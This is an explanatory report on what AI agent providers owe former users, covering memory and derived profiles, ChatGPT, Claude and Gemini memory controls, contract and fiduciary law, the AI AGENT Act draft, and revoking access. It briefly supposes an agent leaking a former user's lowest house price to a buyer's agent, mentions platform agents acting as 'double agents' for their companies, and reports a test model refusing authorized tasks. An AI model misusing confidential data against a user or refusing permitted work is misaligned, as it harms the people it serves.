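# What a Personalized AI Agent Owes a Former User

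## What the agent has learned, where it is kept and how relationships end

A personalized AI agent is software that acts for a particular person and adapts to that person by keeping information between sessions. Most such agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies and, increasingly, to operate other software. People use them to answer letters, compare mortgages, watch an inbox or book a plumber. After a few months, the agent has stored details such as which plumber they use, so they no longer have to explain them. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for at a given time, and its provider is the company that runs it and holds its data. A former user is someone who used to be the principal, regardless of who ended the relationship.

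When a user leaves, a personalized agent may hold years of information about their habits, plans and secrets. Lawyers and doctors have old rules about what they owe former clients and patients, but no single body of rules does the same for AI agents. Data-protection law and agency law (the law of people who act for others) each cover part of the issue. Professional confidentiality rules apply only by analogy, if at all.

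The model itself ordinarily retains nothing from a conversation. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same for every user, so it must receive any information about a particular user as text along with the question. Providers therefore keep a memory store, a database or set of files outside the model, and run software that selects what looks relevant and adds it to the model's input. This is mostly good for someone who wants to leave, because a provider can delete a file without retraining anything. But the store holds much more than notes. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, count among an agent's lasting state its permissions, login credentials, unfinished tasks, audit records and the conditions that make it act unprompted. They coded 435 works on such systems and found that researchers have paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving this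 material than to governing it or giving it up. They don't claim to have covered the whole literature, but the imbalance is unsurprising because the field has mostly been trying to make agents remember.

### The home seller

In this invented example, a woman is leaving a provider whose agent she has used for two years. Her account holds 2,400 conversations and 310 memory entries. The agent has inferred 40 preferences that she never stated. It has access to nine of her other accounts, including her email, her bank and the site where she has listed her house. The provider has also used her data to train an adapter, a small set of extra model weights that it loads alongside the shared model when she logs in.

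She is asking $460,000 for the house, and she has told the agent that she would accept $400,000. A likely buyer uses an agent from the same provider.

The buyer could gain up to $60,000 from the lower figure without ever seeing it, because the buyer's agent would only need to advise a low opening bid and some patience. The secret remains useful to the buyer after the seller closes her account, since the house is still on the market.

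### From a remark to a profile

Suppose the seller typed in March that she would take $400,000 for the house if nothing better turned up by June. The provider's servers store her message, the agent's reply and the time. During the same conversation, the agent also writes a memory entry, "Would accept $400,000 for the house," which leaves out the condition about June.

Later a background process reads her recent conversations and rewrites a summary of her circumstances, which now includes that she is selling a house at $460,000 and is flexible down to about $400,000. Another program adds the conversation to a search index. In a common design, it cuts the text into passages and turns each into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If she asks in May how low she had said she would go, the software converts her question the same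 way and looks for the stored passages with the closest lists, so it can find her old remark even if the two share no words. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*, which is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|) and gets nearer to 1 the more closely they point the same way.

The last item is a line in the learned profile, which holds the agent's own conclusions about her. It reads, "Prefers a quick sale to the best price." The agent inferred this preference, which she never stated, from the March remark and perhaps a couple of questions about moving vans. A search of her records for "400" would miss the line because it contains no figure, but it would still help anyone negotiating against her.

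Every record after the conversation is derived memory, which is made from an earlier record and can remain after that record is gone. The seller can normally open the conversation and the memory entry. She can also see the summary, or some version of it. She can't see the index, and she sees the profile line only if the provider's software selects it for display.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from people who had obtained their data under the European right of access and then donated it. Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that"; the system had started the rest without the user asking. The search would have missed requests worded differently, so the true share of requested entries may be somewhat higher. At 4%, the seller would have asked for about a dozen of her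 310 entries.

The contents were often intimate. Dash and colleagues used a language model to label the entries and found some psychological content in 52% of them. This was mostly wishes and goals, though one entry recorded a user's loneliness and another a fear of failure over career decisions. Human checkers agreed with these labels 93% of the time. The model labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data, but the checkers agreed with those labels only 74% of the time. A lawyer would probably put the share far higher, since European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person.

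Most entries stayed close to what people had written. A model acting as judge rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one participant asked for bands like Nirvana, the system recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That was a reasonable guess, but the participant may never have known of it. The 80 participants were regular users recruited online, and their data comes from an older design of ChatGPT's memory. The newer design infers more from ordinary conversation, so the old figures probably don't overstate how much a system now records unasked.

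### Keys, logs and the adapter

An agent that acts as well as talks needs access to other services. A linked account usually works through a token, a string of characters that the other service issues and that lets the agent in without a password. Sometimes the agent stays logged in instead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 25, 2026 describe a browser in ChatGPT Work, the part of the product that carries out tasks. The user signs in to a website through this browser, and the session may stay open for later tasks. OpenAI does not store the password, but an open session gives the agent much of the same access. The same release lets paying users set up tasks that start whenever a Gmail message or a Slack post arrives, even if the user hasn't opened the app.

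Logs record what the agent did. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists among the data collected the steps Gemini takes to complete a task, screen captures from its remote browser, and cookies that hold the user's website logins. Similar logs for the seller might show that the agent opened a mortgage calculator at $400,000 or drafted a message to her broker about a price cut. These logs are useful to her if something has gone wrong, but they are also one more place where the figure is stored.

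Unlike everything else in the account, the adapter stores numbers rather than sentences. Training has adjusted these numbers so that the model's answers suit her, and nobody can open the adapter and delete a line.

| What the provider holds | In the seller's account | What she can ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,400, in her words and the agent's | All of them, until she deletes them |
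| Memory entries | 310 | Usually a list she can edit |
| Learned profile | 40 inferred preferences, with the summary built around them | Part of it |
| Search index | Numerical codes for passages of her conversations | Nothing |
| Action logs | Tasks run, pages opened, messages drafted | Some, as a task history |
| Access keys | Tokens and open sessions for nine accounts | The list of connections, without the keys |
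| Adapter | One file of weights | Nothing she could read |

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The three best-known assistants all keep memory of this general kind. They differ most in what they show the user and what they keep after the user deletes a conversation.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of separate notes called saved memories. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats at once. In June 2026 it started moving users to a system built on that process, as it announced in *Dreaming*. The system updates memories as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore in July becomes a trip the user took. Users can view and correct a memory summary, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it may leave out details that are less relevant or that come from sources not shown individually. Those sources can include past chats, uploaded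 files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Several of ChatGPT's controls sound more final than they are. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up the topic less often but doesn't delete the source. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. To remove a fact, the user has to find and delete it everywhere it appears, and even then OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

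Anthropic stores Claude's memory as short files, one per topic, which Claude writes to during the conversation and the user can read, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude uses the same files in ordinary chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. Some details, including government ID numbers and financial account numbers, stay out regardless, but a seller's lowest price is on neither list.

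Claude's topic list is easier to inspect than ChatGPT's summary, since Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that the list contains everything Claude remembers. But Claude can also search old chats on request, so if a user deletes a topic file and keeps the original chat, Claude can still find the fact there. Memory entries also remain after the conversation that produced them expires or the user deletes it. Anthropic's older design, which it has been phasing out, removed deleted conversations from memory within 24 hours. The new design gives users finer control, but they have to delete both the memory entry and the chat to remove a fact.

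Gemini got a comparable page only in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a summary sorted into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, with a history of changes. Google officially offers it to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge could open it on a free account elsewhere. Gemini also draws on other Google services the user has connected. In its March 2026 instructions for connected apps, Google tells users who want to remove a fact to delete every chat that contains it and also disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one of these, Gemini may find the fact again in the remaining source.

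Google automatically deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period. But it keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the activity they came from.

### How relationships end

The simplest ending is when the user leaves, as the seller does. She may close her account, cancel the subscription, or just stop opening the app. Only closing the account makes it clear to the provider that the relationship is over. If she just stops opening the app, her nine connections may stay live, and a task triggered by each new email may keep running. What happens to them depends largely on whether the provider treats long silence as an ending.

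A user may instead stay and ask the agent to forget one thing. This can be harder than handling a departure, because the provider can't just empty the account and has to find everything derived from that one fact. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tried this with a harmless fact, that she had two cats. After she removed it, Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats. One journalist's trial proves little about Gemini in general, and proper tests of forgetting are more demanding, but it shows that a deletion can itself leave a trace. In the seller's case, a buyer who saw a note that she had recently removed a minimum price would learn that she had one.

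Sometimes the provider ends the relationship by shutting down the service or selling it. The user doesn't make this decision and may get little notice. In a sale, her records may pass to a company she never chose.

Employers raise a different problem because the company pays for the agent and may be its principal, but the agent has learned an employee's habits. When that employee moves on, the company may hand the agent to a successor. The company holds most of the controls on business accounts. On Claude's plans for organizations, an owner cannot read or edit an individual's memories in the settings, but administrators can export them, and an owner who switches memory off deletes everyone's entries at once. OpenAI covers cases such as merging a personal account into a business one or deactivating a workspace in a separate help article, *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. Merging is awkward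 because it may put an employee's private and work histories in the same place.

The relationship may also end because the user dies. An executor may need the bank records and details of any unfinished sale, and the family may want the conversations. But the user may have told the agent some things precisely because the family would not hear them. The user can no longer say which of these wishes comes first, and the agent's access tokens for linked accounts may still work.

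The seller's departure is the simplest of these, but it still raises four questions for her and the provider. Which of the agent's connections, scheduled tasks and uses of her profile must stop? What must the provider hand over, and does that include the 40 preferences she never stated? What must it erase, and how far down the chain from the March remark to the line about a quick sale? If a copy of the $400,000 figure survives, lawfully or by accident, what may the provider and its agents never use it for while the buyer is preparing an offer?

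## Who owes the duty, and on what ground

The duty has to rest on a company, even if the seller feels that the agent owes it because she told the agent about the $400,000. No court can order a program to keep a secret or to pay for revealing one. Lawyers disagree about the legal basis for the company's duty. Some think that contracts and privacy law are already enough. Others want legislatures to treat providers as fiduciaries, meaning people or companies that the law requires to act loyally for someone else. Agency law already contains such a duty, but it fits AI agents badly. The choice of legal basis matters more to a former user than to a current one, because some duties end when the service does and others continue to cover whatever the company learned.

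### The company behind the software

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, starts from the same rule. Software has no legal personality, so nobody could enforce a duty placed on it, and it has no assets to pay a judgment. The brief therefore uses "agent fiduciary" to mean the companies behind the agent.

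The instrument rule helps the seller only to a limited extent. It mostly determines who is responsible to third parties when a program makes a mistake, and that may well be the user. It doesn't settle what the seller owes the user.

More than one company may also owe the duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues would bind both the developer, which trains the underlying model, and the deployer, which turns it into a service. If these are different firms, the deployer probably holds most of what the seller cares about. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, lists memory, authorization files, payment connections and logs among the things an agent company may add to a model it gets from someone else. The developer might hold only the text that passed through its servers. Making both firms answer for everything would give the seller a second company to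 sue, but would also make the developer responsible for a memory store it can't open. It seems fairer to hold each company responsible for the data and access it controls.

### What contracts and privacy law can do

A large advantage of contract and privacy law is that neither depends on a theory of what an AI agent is. A contract can state the duty exactly, for example by requiring the provider to delete the learned profile within 30 days and never use it for another customer. European data-protection law binds whichever company decides why and how to use personal data, even if that company never owed anyone loyalty. A person keeps her rights under that law after closing her account, for as long as the company holds her data.

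Greenwood prefers contract because courts may take years to decide whether providers are fiduciaries, while a provider can promise specific conduct now. His model contract has the provider accept duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, along with confidentiality and a ban on unauthorized training. To test whether a model would keep to it, he gave the contract to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and ran it through 40 invented consumer scenarios and seven business ones. A second model acting as judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer answers. The failures included cases where the model refused a task the user had authorized. Only two of the 40 scenarios tested whether a seller's payment would sway the agent. It resisted both times, but two cases are too few to show much about loyalty. The exercise does show that someone can write a duty of loyalty precisely enough to test.

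Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok on April 19, 2026, and found that none of the providers accepted a defined duty of loyalty or confidentiality. He also found no clause denying that the company is the user's agent. The providers achieve much the same result as such a clause by warning users not to rely on the output, supplying the service "as is" and making users responsible for what they do with it. According to the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's summary (2026), paying for a consumer subscription did not materially change this.

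OpenAI's agreement for business customers and xAI's enterprise terms are more explicit. Both describe the parties as independent contractors and deny any agency relationship. An employee whose company pays for the agent isn't a party to the company's agreement with the provider, so she would have trouble suing under it, whatever its terms.

Even a user who has a contract may recover little under it. Anthropic's contract with users, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), caps the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and the user's payments over the previous six months, according to the excerpts Greenwood reproduces. If the home seller had paid $20 a month under terms like these, she could recover at most $120 for a leak that cost her $60,000. Google's cap, the greater of $200 and 12 months of fees, would limit her to $240. Courts don't enforce such caps against every kind of claim,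 and some consumer laws override them, but a lawyer deciding whether to take her case would still look at the cap first.

Google also advises Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. This is sensible advice, but it would also help Google argue that a user who typed in a secret had no reason to expect it to be kept confidential.

None of this is inevitable. Greenwood notes that companies selling software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's agent for limited purposes and to keep its clients' information confidential. They do so because of *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to an outsider who works as the lawyer's agent and is needed for the legal advice. If a software company refused that role, its customers could lose their privilege. By contrast, in *United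 States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York denied privilege to material that a defendant had produced on his own initiative with the public version of Claude. The court had several reasons, and it left open whether the result might differ if a lawyer had directed the work.

So providers do accept duties of confidence when customers won't buy without them. Individual consumers seldom have that leverage, and someone who is leaving has none. This lack of leverage is the main weakness of relying on contract here. The seller agreed to the terms when she signed up, probably without thinking about leaving, and a promise about her data outlasts the account only if the terms say so.

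In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can fill part of the gap because it may act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that its AI cases have so far mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about an AI lawyer. A provider that promised to delete a profile and then kept it would fit that pattern. If the provider had promised nothing, the FTC would have to show that keeping or using the profile was unfair. The FTC has used its power over unfair practices more lately, including against manipulative website designs and egregious data collection by app developers, but it hasn't yet shown how it would treat AI agents.

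Developers also publish rules for their models, notably Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Much of each document concerns whose instructions the model should follow, namely those of the developer, the business that built the product and the current user. A woman who has closed her account gives no instructions, so in later conversations she is a third party. Under both documents, the model should also consider harm to other people. That could help her, but only if the model knew that the figure it was working with had come from a former user. Unless a provider's terms adopt such a document, it is guidance for training and not a promise she can enforce.

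### Information fiduciaries

The argument for a fiduciary duty begins with the user's weak position. A patient can't check most of what a doctor does and has to reveal a great deal to get help, so the law does not leave the doctor's loyalty to negotiation. The law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms similarly, as "information fiduciaries". *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the proposal as requiring a platform to keep its customers' data private and secure, act in their best interests, and pass the data only to others who had agreed to similar rules.

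This fits former users fairly well. The company owes the duty because it knows things about a person that she had to reveal to be served, and it still knows them after she leaves. Under the rule about passing data on, the duty can also bind a company she never dealt with, if that company receives her data.

Genasci Smith and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and think the case is stronger there. An agent can combine data from several services and infer an illness or financial trouble that the user never mentioned. It also makes choices the user doesn't see. Their main example is Amazon's "Buy for Me", which buys goods from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. Amazon has reasons to keep shoppers in its app, to collect data on purchases from competitors and perhaps to favor its advertisers, and it doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs its own products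 against the alternatives. Disclosure alone wouldn't solve this, since few people have the time or knowledge to act on it.

They propose that Congress impose four obligations on developers and deployers:

- They would disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions.
- They would not steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
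- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- They would get the user's consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

For someone who has left, the obligation on data matters most, because the others mainly govern an agent that is still working for her. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that it covers all data acquired through the delegation and "every subsequent use" of that data. They compare it to the rule for lawyers, who breach their duty of loyalty if they use what they learned from one client to benefit another, even if the first client loses nothing. On that reasoning, the home seller would have to prove only that the provider used her figure, not that the buyer's low bid cost her anything.

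The proposal could still leave her out. It contains no express rule for the end of the relationship. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with delegated authority and only within the scope of that delegation, and a provider could argue that the delegation ended when she closed her account. That argument is hard to reconcile with a duty over every later use. The delegation is probably better read as limiting which data the duty covers, not how long it lasts, and a statute should say so. The duty would also begin with sectors such as health care and finance, where fiduciary rules already exist. An agent helping with a house sale might not qualify, even though the figure it holds is financial. The consent exception may also be wide, depending on how much consent a provider can obtain through a box ticked at sign-up.

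The best-known objection comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), which is about advertising platforms. Corporate directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a duty to put users first would conflict with those duties. A company that earns its money by collecting data and selling attention can't serve its users' best interests without giving up much of its business, whereas doctors face no comparable conflict. Courts would therefore either break the business model or, more likely, weaken the duty until it required very little. The language of trust might also make the companies look better than they are and draw support away from firmer measures, such as antitrust enforcement or direct limits on what they may do with data.

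Directors must pursue profit within the law, so a company that obeys a statute protecting users doesn't wrong its shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that in health care and finance, duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. The worry about a watered-down duty is more serious than the one about shareholders, because "act in the user's best interests" gives an engineer much less guidance than "delete the profile within 30 days."

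Subscriptions would ease the conflict with advertisers but would not remove the seller's problem, which is a conflict between two users. The buyer is still a paying customer, and the provider gains if the buyer's agent gives good advice, while the seller has left and pays nothing. A provider with no advertising would have the same reason to favor the buyer, so it makes sense to combine a loyalty duty with specific data rules for former users.

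### Why agency law fits badly

Agency law seems the obvious source of these duties, since it already requires an agent to be loyal to a principal and not to misuse confidential information. Under the *Restatement*, an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. The label the parties use isn't decisive. The seller could therefore argue that the provider became her agent, whatever its terms say, because it offered to answer her letters and deal with her bank, she accepted, and it did the work.

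The argument has a problem with control, because the seller can tell the program what to do but can't direct the company that built it. For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges alone will impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers. They use agency law as a template for the duty's content and look to a statute or regulation to create it.

The company also controls the agent. It chooses the model, writes the standing instructions sent with every request, and can change both without asking the user. An agent may therefore serve the company while appearing to serve the user, which is why Goodman describes some platform assistants as potential "double agents". When the relationship ends, the seller loses what little control she had, while the company still has the software, the data and perhaps the credentials for her accounts.

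Loyalty is also hard to define for software that has to guess what its user wants. Goodman cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who finds that an agent's duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit does not carry over easily to AI and would need mechanisms built into both AI agents and the rules that govern them. Goodman adds that an honest mistake about a shopper's preferences may be hard to distinguish from favoritism toward the company. A former user's case is often simpler, because the buyer's agent can refrain from using the seller's lowest price without the subtle judgment it may need to serve the buyer well.

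Greenwood sees a risk for providers too. If they try to avoid agency and fail, a court may find a broader relationship than they planned for. He would rather they accept an agency role with stated limits, as the legal software companies do. Those limits would have to cover what happens when a user leaves.

### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, the bill that comes closest to imposing these duties is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists only its introduction and referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill is not law, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before this Congress ends in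 early January 2027.

The bill is mainly about competition. It would let people bring an agent of their choice to large online platforms, and the agent's duties are in effect a condition of that access. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) lists the freedom to change agents among the bill's aims. The duties appear in a single subsection of the June draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same core duties in the version Warner introduced, including the limits on data and the ban on waivers.

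The June draft covers a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. A platform counts as large if it has more than 50 million U.S. customers or subscribers. The seller's agent would probably qualify through her email account, even if her bank and the house-listing site were too small.

**Use and retention.** The agent may not collect, use or share a user's data except as "reasonably necessary to provide the services the user has delegated". Once the seller revokes her delegation, no such service remains, so on a natural reading no further use is necessary. This is the best clause in the draft for a former user. It would bar the agent from passing the seller's $400,000 figure to the buyer's agent.

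The draft restricts storage less. The first half of the clause limits collection, use and sharing, but not retention. The second half forbids retention only for advertising, behavioral profiling, sale or another secondary commercial purpose. A provider that kept her conversations in a backup or a security log would not obviously break either half. None of the agent's duties requires deletion when the service ends. The agent must also keep records of its actions and give them to the user on request, except for records she has told it to delete. That exception implies that she can ask for deletion, but it does not require the agent to comply.

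The draft defines user data as information that an online provider processes and can link to a person, which includes the 40 inferred preferences. But the clause on use protects only data that the user provided or that the agent accessed on her behalf. Read strictly, the clause doesn't cover an inference such as "prefers a quick sale to the best price." Relying on a conclusion drawn from her messages should count as using her messages. The FTC could settle the point in the regulations it would have to write under the act.

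**Loyalty.** The draft also forbids the agent to benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her foreseeable harm or act against her directions. These prohibitions apply only to how the agent accesses or manages her own accounts, content and online dealings. They would cover an agent that kept reading a former user's email after she told it to stop, but not advice to the buyer, because that advice never touches her accounts. To challenge the advice, she would have to rely on the clause about data.

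An agent may not hand its authority to another company's agent or system without the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and whoever receives the authority takes on the same duties. If the provider sold its business, the buyer would not inherit the right to use the user's bank account without that permission. The clause covers only authority, not data, so the limits on sharing would determine whether her records could be transferred.

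Under the draft, the FTC would have to ensure that users can easily withdraw a delegation and that platforms are notified promptly. The platform "may" then cut off the agent, but the draft doesn't require it to, which is odd because the user has already withdrawn permission.

**Waiver.** No contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can reduce the agent's duties. This rule is stricter than the proposal from Genasci Smith and colleagues, which would allow other uses of data with informed consent. The rule would prevent a provider from adding a release to the form people click through when they close an account. It would also prevent a user from knowingly agreeing to some secondary commercial uses she didn't mind. That trade-off seems fair for someone who is leaving, since she has little to gain from consenting and may want the process over quickly.

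A provider might argue that all these duties ended when the seller withdrew her authorization, because the draft defines a custodial user agent as one the user has authorized. But other users still authorize the same agent, and the clause protects data provided by "a user" without requiring that she remain one. The provider's reading would also let it do the day after she left what it could not do the day before. A court or the FTC would probably reject that reading. One added sentence, applying the data duties for as long as the provider holds the data, would settle the question.

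The draft is also weak on who answers for a breach. It expressly places the duties on the agent, which is software. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to see that its agents comply, and the draft attributes violations to the provider when they form a pattern or practice. Davis Wright Tremaine treats the duties as effectively binding providers, which is surely the intention. Still, a single misuse of a former user's secret might not amount to a pattern, and the provider could argue that its measures were reasonable.

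The seller couldn't sue under the June draft in any case. She could complain to the FTC, which would treat a violation as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, and it could remove the provider from its register. The lack of a private right to sue looks deliberate. Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes such a right in the same package for people whose likeness is used in AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The draft would displace state law only where the two conflict, so she could still bring a state claim for breach of contract or confidence.

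Goodman doubts that the FTC can handle enforcement. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's power to fire members of independent commissions, which makes enforcement more political. She also points out that the records the draft depends on may not show why an agent acted as it did, and that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them. A provider with an approved certifier's seal of good standing would be presumed to have complied unless someone rebutted the presumption.

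Genasci Smith and colleagues don't rely on private lawsuits alone, because users rarely see a breach and usually lose too little to sue. The seller could lose a lot, but she is no more able to detect a breach, since all she would notice is a low offer from a patient buyer.

| Ground | Who owes the duty | What survives the ending | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The provider | Promises drafted to outlast the account | The former user, subject to any valid liability cap |
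| European data-protection law | The company that decides why and how to use the data | Rights over the data while the company holds it | The former user, regulators and courts |
| US consumer-protection law | The provider | The ban on deceptive or unfair handling of data it still has | The FTC |
| Fiduciary statute proposed by Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developers and deployers | Limits on every later use of the data, though with no express rule for the ending | Regulators, and users if Congress lets them sue |
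| Agency law | The provider, if a court finds that it agreed to act as an agent | The duty not to misuse confidential information | The former user, in court |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | The agent as worded, and the provider in practice | Limits on use and sharing, with no express duty to delete | The FTC, after a user's complaint or by its own choice |
| Developers' rules for models | Nobody, unless the provider's terms adopt them | General concern for third parties | The developer |

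## Ending the agent's access and handing over records and the profile

When the seller decides to leave, her agent can still act for her. It has access to nine accounts, and the next email from her broker may trigger a task. The first step is therefore to stop the agent. She needs her account with the provider to collect her records, so she should keep it open until she has them, and the provider should delete nothing before then.

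### Withdrawing permission

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal can nearly always withdraw an agent's actual authority, even if she had agreed not to. Actual authority is the permission the agent reasonably believes it has. The withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Since the law treats the program as an instrument, the provider is the one who must have notice.

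Closing the account gives that notice. A long silence may also end the agent's actual authority, which lasts only until circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal no longer wants it to act. Six months without a login might be enough for an agent that sends her house listings, but not for one she set up to pay the gas bill unattended. A sensible provider would ask her after a few months which tasks she still wants done.

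Withdrawing permission in law doesn't end the agent's technical access. Most linked accounts use a protocol called OAuth, in which the other service, say the bank, issues two tokens. An access token lets the agent in, often for about an hour, and a longer-lived refresh token lets it get new access tokens. If the provider only deletes its copies, the bank will still accept the refresh token from anyone else who has it, so someone has to tell the bank to cancel it. The provider can send the bank a revocation request. The seller can also remove the agent from the bank's list of connected apps, which is safer because she can see the result. Even then, an access token may work until it expires, since some services check only its signature and expiry date.

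A browser session needs a separate step because the agent holds a login cookie there, not a token. Signing out of all devices usually ends the session. She should also change any password she typed into a chat.

Canceling the agent's keys doesn't undo what it did with them. If it set up a rule that forwards her broker's mail, or a monthly payment to a storage company, both will continue. Information the agent has already fetched also stays. When a user disconnects an app from ChatGPT, OpenAI stops future access to the app but keeps past conversations that used its content. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, an existing shared link to a chat still works after the user locks the chat, so the user has to delete the link as well.

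The agent may also have passed work to other agents. When these are people or companies, agency law calls them subagents and treats them as agents of the original principal too. A revocation takes effect only on notice, so if a moving company's booking agent works for the seller's agent, it needs separate notice. It may also hold its own token, which might still work after the first agent's token is canceled. Few users know that these other agents exist, and usually only the provider can find and stop them, because it has the logs.

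People who have been dealing with the agent also need to know that its access has ended. Ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent speaks for her. Suppose the seller let her agent arrange everything with the moving company for six weeks. Two days after she closes the account, a message still in the queue goes out and confirms a $900 van. The company has no reason to doubt the message, and she may well owe the $900. Treating the program as only an instrument doesn't help her, because the message then looks like her own.

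The house itself is safer, because where the law requires a signed document to prove an agent's authority, as it commonly does for sales of land, a stray email ordinarily can't bind her to sell. A short note to the broker, the moving company and the agent's other recent contacts would remove most of the remaining risk, since nobody who has read it can reasonably believe that the agent still acts for her.

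### Unfinished business and a final account

If the seller revokes every key at once, the agent may be unable to finish a task she still wants done. For example, if it has reserved the van and must confirm by Friday, she could lose the van and the deposit. Unless she suspects that the agent is misbehaving, it is better to stop new tasks first, get a list of open ones, and decide which to finish herself and which to cancel. She can then revoke each key as soon as no task on the list needs it.

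Human agents already owe their principals something like this list. Section 8.12 of the Restatement requires an agent to keep accounts of money and other property that it receives or pays out for the principal, and to show her those accounts. Florida and Maine statutes require people who hold a power of attorney to keep a record of all receipts, payments and transactions. The trade association Oregon Realtors explains that the duty to keep accounts rarely causes trouble in real estate, because the only client money that agents typically handle is the buyer's deposit.

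An AI agent seldom holds money, but it can spend the seller's and make promises in her name. A useful final account would cover commitments as well as payments, including subscriptions, bookings, offers with a deadline and any other agents that the AI agent used. Agency law probably does not require a provider to produce all of this, particularly a provider whose terms deny that it is an agent. But the provider already has the logs, and without a list the seller would have to read two years of messages to find out what she has agreed to.

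### Why export comes before deletion

An export can contain only what still exists. OpenAI can't restore chats that the user has already deleted, according to its *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. A ChatGPT export can take up to seven days to arrive, and if the user requested it in the app's settings, the download link expires 24 hours after she receives it. She has to be signed in to the account she requested it from, so she may be unable to use the link if she closes that account before downloading the file.

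Some privacy controls also destroy records that a departing user may want. In Claude, "Pause memory" keeps existing memories and stops new ones, while "Reset memory" permanently deletes them all. In ChatGPT, turning off the setting that draws on chat history schedules what the system learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days. While the seller waits for her file, she should stop new learning with a control that doesn't delete what is already stored.

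Providers can also set deadlines. When Anthropic moved users to its new memory design, it gave them until September 9, 2026, to export the old version. OpenAI advises anyone merging a personal workspace into an employer's to download and check an export first, because they may not be able to reach the old workspace afterward and most business accounts have no self-service export.

The action logs may also be the only evidence if the agent ever sent the $400,000 figure to someone. A provider that has made a mistake has reason to prefer a quick deletion, so the user should request the records before asking the provider to erase them.

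### What the law lets her take

If European law covers the seller, two rights in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, help her. One is the right to data portability in Article 20. The company must supply her data "in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", as quoted in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), and she may pass it to another company. She can also have the old provider send it directly where that is technically feasible. The right applies to automated processing based on her consent or on a contract with her.

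It also covers only data that she "provided". In guidelines revised in 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data-protection regulators, interpreted that word to include what a service observes as someone uses it, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. The guidelines exclude what the company infers from that data, such as a credit score. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) applies the same distinction to chatbots and concludes that the right often doesn't cover the system's own outputs.

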